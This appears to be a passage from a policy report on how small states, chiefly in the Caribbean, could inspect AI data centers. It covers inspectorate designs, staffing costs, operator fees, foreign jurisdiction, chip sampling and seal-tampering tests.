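If the region has only a roster of experts, Trinidad and Tobago's government decides whether anyone investigates the extra power. A minister might ask Barbados to lend an electrical engineer and a network engineer, but Barbados may decline. If the engineers come, they enter on a Trinidadian official's warrant and report to the minister, who can question the operator, fine it or do nothing. Other governments may never learn about the extra power. The minister can also avoid the problem by not asking for help. The Pacific's shared aviation office found that few governments request a service that might criticize them.

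A host could limit its own discretion in advance. The operator's license might require two visits a year, on dates the roster's coordinator picks, and require that the other members receive a copy of each report. Trinidad and Tobago could still write such terms into its agreements with the two American firms if it has not yet signed final deals, which seems likely.

A standing regional inspectorate would work under a treaty, as Euratom does. Its director would send inspectors based on the meter reading, and Trinidadian officials could accompany them but not stop them. If the operator refused entry, the inspectorate would need a court order. CARICOM members might give the power to issue one to the Caribbean Court of Justice, which already rules on disputes about the community's founding treaty. The findings would go to a council of member governments, and the treaty would need to bar the host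 from voting on its own case. The council could only tell Trinidad and Tobago to act, because the national government would keep control of the police and the power to revoke a license.

A regional office of an international inspectorate would take its orders from a global headquarters. Local staff would maintain the seals and cameras, and headquarters would send specialists for other work. No such inspectorate exists, but the idea has some support from governments. Singapore's foreign minister said in September 2026 that managing AI risks could require a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

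Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate modeled on the OPCW. It would monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and inspect sites when something looked wrong. An anomaly in computing would trigger an inspection automatically. They want the automatic trigger because no state has formally demanded an inspection of a suspected violator backed by a great power. A small host whose data center belongs to an American company might likewise go unchallenged, because its neighbors may not want to accuse it. Under an automatic rule, the extra 30 megawatts would start the inspection without an accusation from any state. A regional inspectorate could adopt the same rule.

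| | Roster called by the host | Standing regional inspectorate | Regional office of an international inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders an inspection | The host's government | The inspectorate's director | The worldwide headquarters |
| Who may refuse | The host, the specialist's home state, and the operator unless national law requires entry | Nobody in a member state, if the treaty binds operators | Nobody in a state that has joined the treaty |
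| Who sees the findings | The host's government | All member governments | Headquarters, then the treaty's governing board |
| Who acts on them | The host's government | The regional council, through the host's courts and police | The governing board, perhaps through the UN Security Council |

A region could start with the roster and add a treaty right of entry later, which would give it something close to ABACC.

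Under any of these arrangements, inspectors need a declaration to check against. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed whether 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. The IAEA requires itemized lists of the nuclear material at a site. The AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of a data center's hardware, including its chips, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, because no central body can demand it. But a host state can demand it on its own territory, so several small states could agree on one form and each require it by national law.

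Krawec is more optimistic about a shared database of news reports, company announcements and shipping information, which requires no one's consent. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining their version. One part-time official could probably run a small regional one.

### What ten inspectors would cost

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year. Senior engineers who work on frontier AI, the most capable models, may earn $500,000–3 million. The choice between these pay scales affects the budget far more than the exact number of inspectors does.

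| Team | Salaries per year | Share for each of eight members |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people on inspectors' pay | $0.8–1.3 million | $0.1–0.16 million |
| The same ten, plus 20 days of a frontier engineer's time | $0.85–1.6 million | $0.11–0.2 million |
| Eight on inspectors' pay and two on frontier pay | $1.6–7 million | $0.2–0.9 million |
| Ten people on frontier pay | $5–30 million | $0.6–3.75 million |

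These figures leave out flights, equipment, pensions and an office. Even the cheapest team would cost these governments more than they are used to paying for this kind of work. CARICOM's coordinator for Resolution 1540 had a budget of about CDN$275,000 a year, which Canada paid.

Most of the team, including its electrical and network engineers, would not need frontier expertise. A frontier engineer would help decide how slow the links between groups of chips must be, whether a training record looks plausible, and what someone could do with 3,000 chips that inspectors cannot account for. These questions come up a few times a year. Twenty days of a frontier engineer's time, a tenth of a 200-day working year, would cost $50,000–300,000 at the salaries above, although consultants usually charge more per day than employees earn.

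Keeping good people may be harder than hiring them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that arms control has mostly recruited from fields where private companies offer few alternatives, while AI companies would gladly hire AI inspectors. They also think the OPCW has made its staff losses worse by limiting inspectors to seven years. In a ten-person team, the same limit would force out an average of 1.4 people a year, in addition to any who resigned. The team would have to stagger its contracts so that both network engineers didn't have to leave at the same time.

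An inspector who hopes to work for an operator may also be lenient with it. The usual remedy is to make inspectors wait a year or two before joining a company they have inspected, but that makes a modestly paid job even less attractive.

### Borrowed staff and operators' fees

A company, university or foreign government could second staff to the team, lending them while still paying their salaries. This would be the cheapest way to get frontier expertise, but secondees may not be impartial because they expect to return to their employers. An engineer from an AI company could safely teach the team how training runs work, but should not inspect that company's data center or a rival's. A secondee from the US government would have trouble convincing China that an American operator had passed inspection.

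Universities are probably a better source for the Caribbean. The University of the West Indies has already helped run CARICOM's customs training. A network engineer could lecture there for half the year and inspect for the other half. The pool would pay half a salary, and teaching would help the engineer keep up with the field between inspections. Universities also lose AI specialists to industry, so this would not solve the retention problem.

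Operators could fund the team through license fees. The two data centers planned in Trinidad and Tobago could hold at most about 345,000 H100 chips. If their operators paid the full cost of a ten-person team at the top of the inspectors' pay scale, the fee would be less than $4 per chip a year. At the top of the frontier scale, it would be $87. If only the smaller center opened, the fees would be about $11 and $261. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the fees based on the inspectors' scale would add little to an operator's costs.

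A team paid by operators may want to keep them happy. To reduce that risk, the law could fix the fee for several years and require operators to pay it into a regional fund, so that they would owe the same amount whatever the team reported. Fees would also arrive too late to cover training, which has to happen before the first chips are installed. The team would have to find that money elsewhere, most likely from a donor.

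### Competition for investment

A government that has promised voters a data center may prefer lenient inspectors. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* compares the current race to host these centers with small countries' earlier use of low taxes to attract banks. Trinidad and Tobago's announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs. Mauritius is investing in undersea cables to host larger AI centers, and Costa Rica advertises its renewable electricity.

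Small hosts have especially little leverage when they bid for training centers. Companies like to run finished models close to their customers, because small delays matter, but they can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity. A developer who dislikes one country's inspectors can therefore look elsewhere. The host gains leverage after construction because the company cannot move the building, although it can remove the chips.

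Common rules would stop Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago from undercutting each other, but a company could still choose Costa Rica or Mauritius, neither of which belongs to CARICOM.

The inspection fee alone should not drive companies away. At 1.3 kilowatts, a chip uses about 11,400 kilowatt-hours a year, so a one-cent difference in the price of a kilowatt-hour changes its yearly electricity bill by $114. A fee of $4 per chip is equivalent to a difference of about 0.03 cents. Only the most expensive team, funded by a single data center, would cost as much per chip as a noticeable rise in the price of electricity. Companies are more likely to worry about leaked secrets and interrupted work. A team that stays away from model weights and gives its inspectors short, fixed tasks would reduce both risks.

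Chip suppliers could do more than a regional agreement to discourage lenient hosts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States. Every AI project whose chips could be identified used American designs. If the United States sold chips only to data centers that accepted inspection, a lenient host would get none. The United States made a similar demand of Europe's nuclear industry in the 1950s. But Washington is now encouraging American companies to build abroad, partly to keep other countries from choosing Chinese technology, and a strict condition on sales would work against that.

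### Enough work for a team

The Caribbean has no large AI data center in operation, and only three under discussion. Suppose each one received four inspections a year, each taking four people five days, and a two-day visit every month from two camera technicians. That comes to 80 + 48 = 128 working days a year per center, or 384 for all three. A team of ten has 2,000 working days a year, so these visits would take up 19% of its time.

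A core of three people would be busy 64% of the time, which is far more sensible. To keep ten people equally busy, the region would need ten such centers. Three people could not cover every specialism, so they would need part-time colleagues from power companies, telecommunications regulators and universities. ABACC's inspectors already work this way. The part-timers could practice at Trinidad and Tobago's five existing data centers, where the racks, cables and cameras are much like those in an AI center.

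Some of the planned centers may never open. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or similar setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied. The true figure is probably higher, since their data end in the third quarter of 2024, when many of the projects were still being planned. Governments would be unwise to hire a permanent team because of a memorandum. They could agree on the legal terms and train a roster now, then hire the core staff when construction begins.

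### Foreign operators and their home governments

The hardest objection to answer is that another government may have more power over the data center than the host does. A state has authority over what happens on its territory, but it can also claim authority over its companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. To find out how often this could matter, Richardson and colleagues recorded the home country of each project's operator and weighted the projects by investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

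| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host's own company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate relatively few of the projects, but many of the most expensive ones. They account for about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator. An estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Richardson and colleagues add American companies' 48% share of the capacity elsewhere and calculate that Washington might claim some authority over about 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

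This estimate is rough because it rests on public reports of existing and planned projects in 123 countries, and those reports often omit the cost. The American share may be too high because China publishes little about its data centers. The study covers countries of all sizes and gives no separate figure for small states. Still, Trinidad and Tobago fits the pattern fairly well. An American company is behind the smaller planned center, and no operator had been named for the larger one by late July 2026.

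If a regional team asked to see the repair records for missing chips, the operator could reply that its home government had forbidden it to share them. The host state could then revoke the license or cut off the electricity, but it probably wouldn't, because it would lose the investment and start a quarrel with Washington. The US government could order the company to produce the same records without sending anyone to the Caribbean.

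The host can offer access in return. Washington can demand records from an American operator, but it needs the host's permission to send officials into the building to check them. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries. The host could therefore trade access for records. The regional team would count the chips and maintain the cameras, and the home government would order the operator to cooperate and share what the team needs. Negotiating jointly would give eight small states a better chance of getting this deal, much as it helped CARICOM's members in trade talks.

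A Caribbean team might need only one such agreement, because American operators are common throughout the Americas. An African team would probably need two, because Chinese companies operate data centers in countries such as Ghana, Senegal and Zambia, while Kenya and Namibia have both American and Chinese operators. If an operator's home government refuses any agreement, a regional team can still monitor a data center's electricity use and the cargo arriving at the port, but it will not learn much about what happens inside.

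### Trusting the neighbors' inspectors

If an agreement limited both American and Chinese AI companies, China would want to know that an American data center in Trinidad was obeying it. A report by inspectors from Barbados and Guyana might not reassure China much. Their governments trade with the same partners, may want data centers of their own, and will need Trinidad and Tobago's help on other matters.

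Outsiders could take over some of the decisions that a biased inspector might abuse, starting with which chips to check. If an operator declares 115,000 chips, numbered from 0, the United States and China could each seal a number in an envelope before the visit, and the inspectors would open both at the data center. If the numbers were 71,204 and 60,515, the inspectors would add them to get 131,719, subtract 115,000, and check chip 16,719. Neither government could steer the choice without knowing the other's number, and the operator could not prepare for it. Computers could select a sample of 299 chips the same way in a moment.

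The inspectors could still lie about what they found. To make this harder, the team could send people from at least two countries on every inspection, photograph every chip and seal, and give copies of the evidence to an outside body. If the chips had built-in secret keys, China could also supply random numbers for them to respond to and check the answers itself. These measures would make a false report difficult, but inspectors could still miss a locked room they had not been told to check.

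States outside the region would probably want their own inspectors too, just as the IAEA inspects alongside Euratom. The regional team would do the frequent, routine inspections, and the outside inspectors would come less often to check its work. Without outside inspectors, a regional team's findings may satisfy its own members but are unlikely to settle a dispute between great powers.

### The regional AI bodies that exist

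At a summit in October 2025, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to create an AI safety network called ASEAN AI SAFE. Only two of ASEAN's 11 members, Brunei and Timor-Leste, have fewer than 1.5 million people, but the other nine differ widely in AI expertise. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. Its members are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help develop safeguards, which are a regional coordinator's tasks and don't involve entering a data center.

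The declaration left the network's structure and funding for ministers to settle. The US-ASEAN Business Council described plans for a secretariat in Malaysia under a council of senior officials. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The headquarters had been due to open early that year, but in July ASEAN's Secretary-General still said the network would be formally established "within this year" (Kao, *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*, 2026). No report of a launch, budget or staff numbers has turned up since.

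ASEAN has plenty of outside partners, but neither Australia nor Japan mentioned inspectors when announcing AI safety work in November 2026. Australia's digital package, announced on 16 November, includes work on AI safety standards, though the prime minister gave few details about funding, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). Japan announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security the next day, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026).

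Southeast Asia has enough data centers to occupy an inspection team. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have invested in Malaysia, and a Chinese company has committed $5 billion to a center on the Indonesian island of Batam (GZERO Media). A lack of sites therefore cannot explain why ASEAN has chosen a voluntary network. Its governments have evidently not wanted a body that could inspect their data centers, and no treaty requires one.

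The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, but it is a policy document and gives nobody a right to inspect. It is unclear whether the AU or CARICOM had any technical staff working on data centers by late 2026.

### A shared place to test chips, seals and models

A regional team would need somewhere to practice and examine equipment, though a useful facility could be quite small. One server with eight genuine AI chips would let inspectors learn what the chips look like, how much power they draw and how their identifiers work. They could also compare a suspicious chip from a customs shipment with a real one. A workbench and a few cameras would be enough for trying to open seals without leaving traces.

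*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is much more ambitious, arguing that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install special verification hardware in data centers and build a "mutually verified data center", where rival states could check evidence without revealing their secrets to each other. Building one would need countries such as the United States and China to cooperate. A region of small states could offer a neutral site, but could not design the facility or vouch for its security on its own.

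Testing AI models would be the least urgent job for a small regional facility, because other countries are likely to do it better. Australia, for example, plans to introduce a law in early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models, and small states could ask to see the results. If the facility did test models, it could avoid storing a company's secret weights by testing models that anyone can download or by accessing others over the internet.

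The facility's results would carry little weight until outsiders had tested its staff. The OPCW's tests for chemical laboratories are a good model. For AI inspectors, outside organizers might prepare:

- a batch of seals, some of which the organizers have opened and closed again;
- genuine chips mixed with weaker ones that carry false labels;
- a declared list that does not quite match the racks in a practice hall;
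- recordings of a chip's power use, a few of them with hidden training.

The test needs enough tampered seals to show how reliable the inspectors are. Inspectors who catch 90% of tampered seals have a 35% chance of catching all ten in a small test, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35, but just under a 5% chance of catching all 29 in a larger one. A team that catches all 29 therefore probably has a detection rate above 90%. The test would also need plenty of intact seals. Inspectors who call one of them tampered should fail, just as a chemical laboratory fails for a false positive, because a false accusation could close a data center and embarrass a government.

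Inspectors would also have to retake some tests often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A certificate for checking seals might last several years, but one for recognizing hidden training could be out of date within a year. The region would need an outside partner to keep writing new tests.
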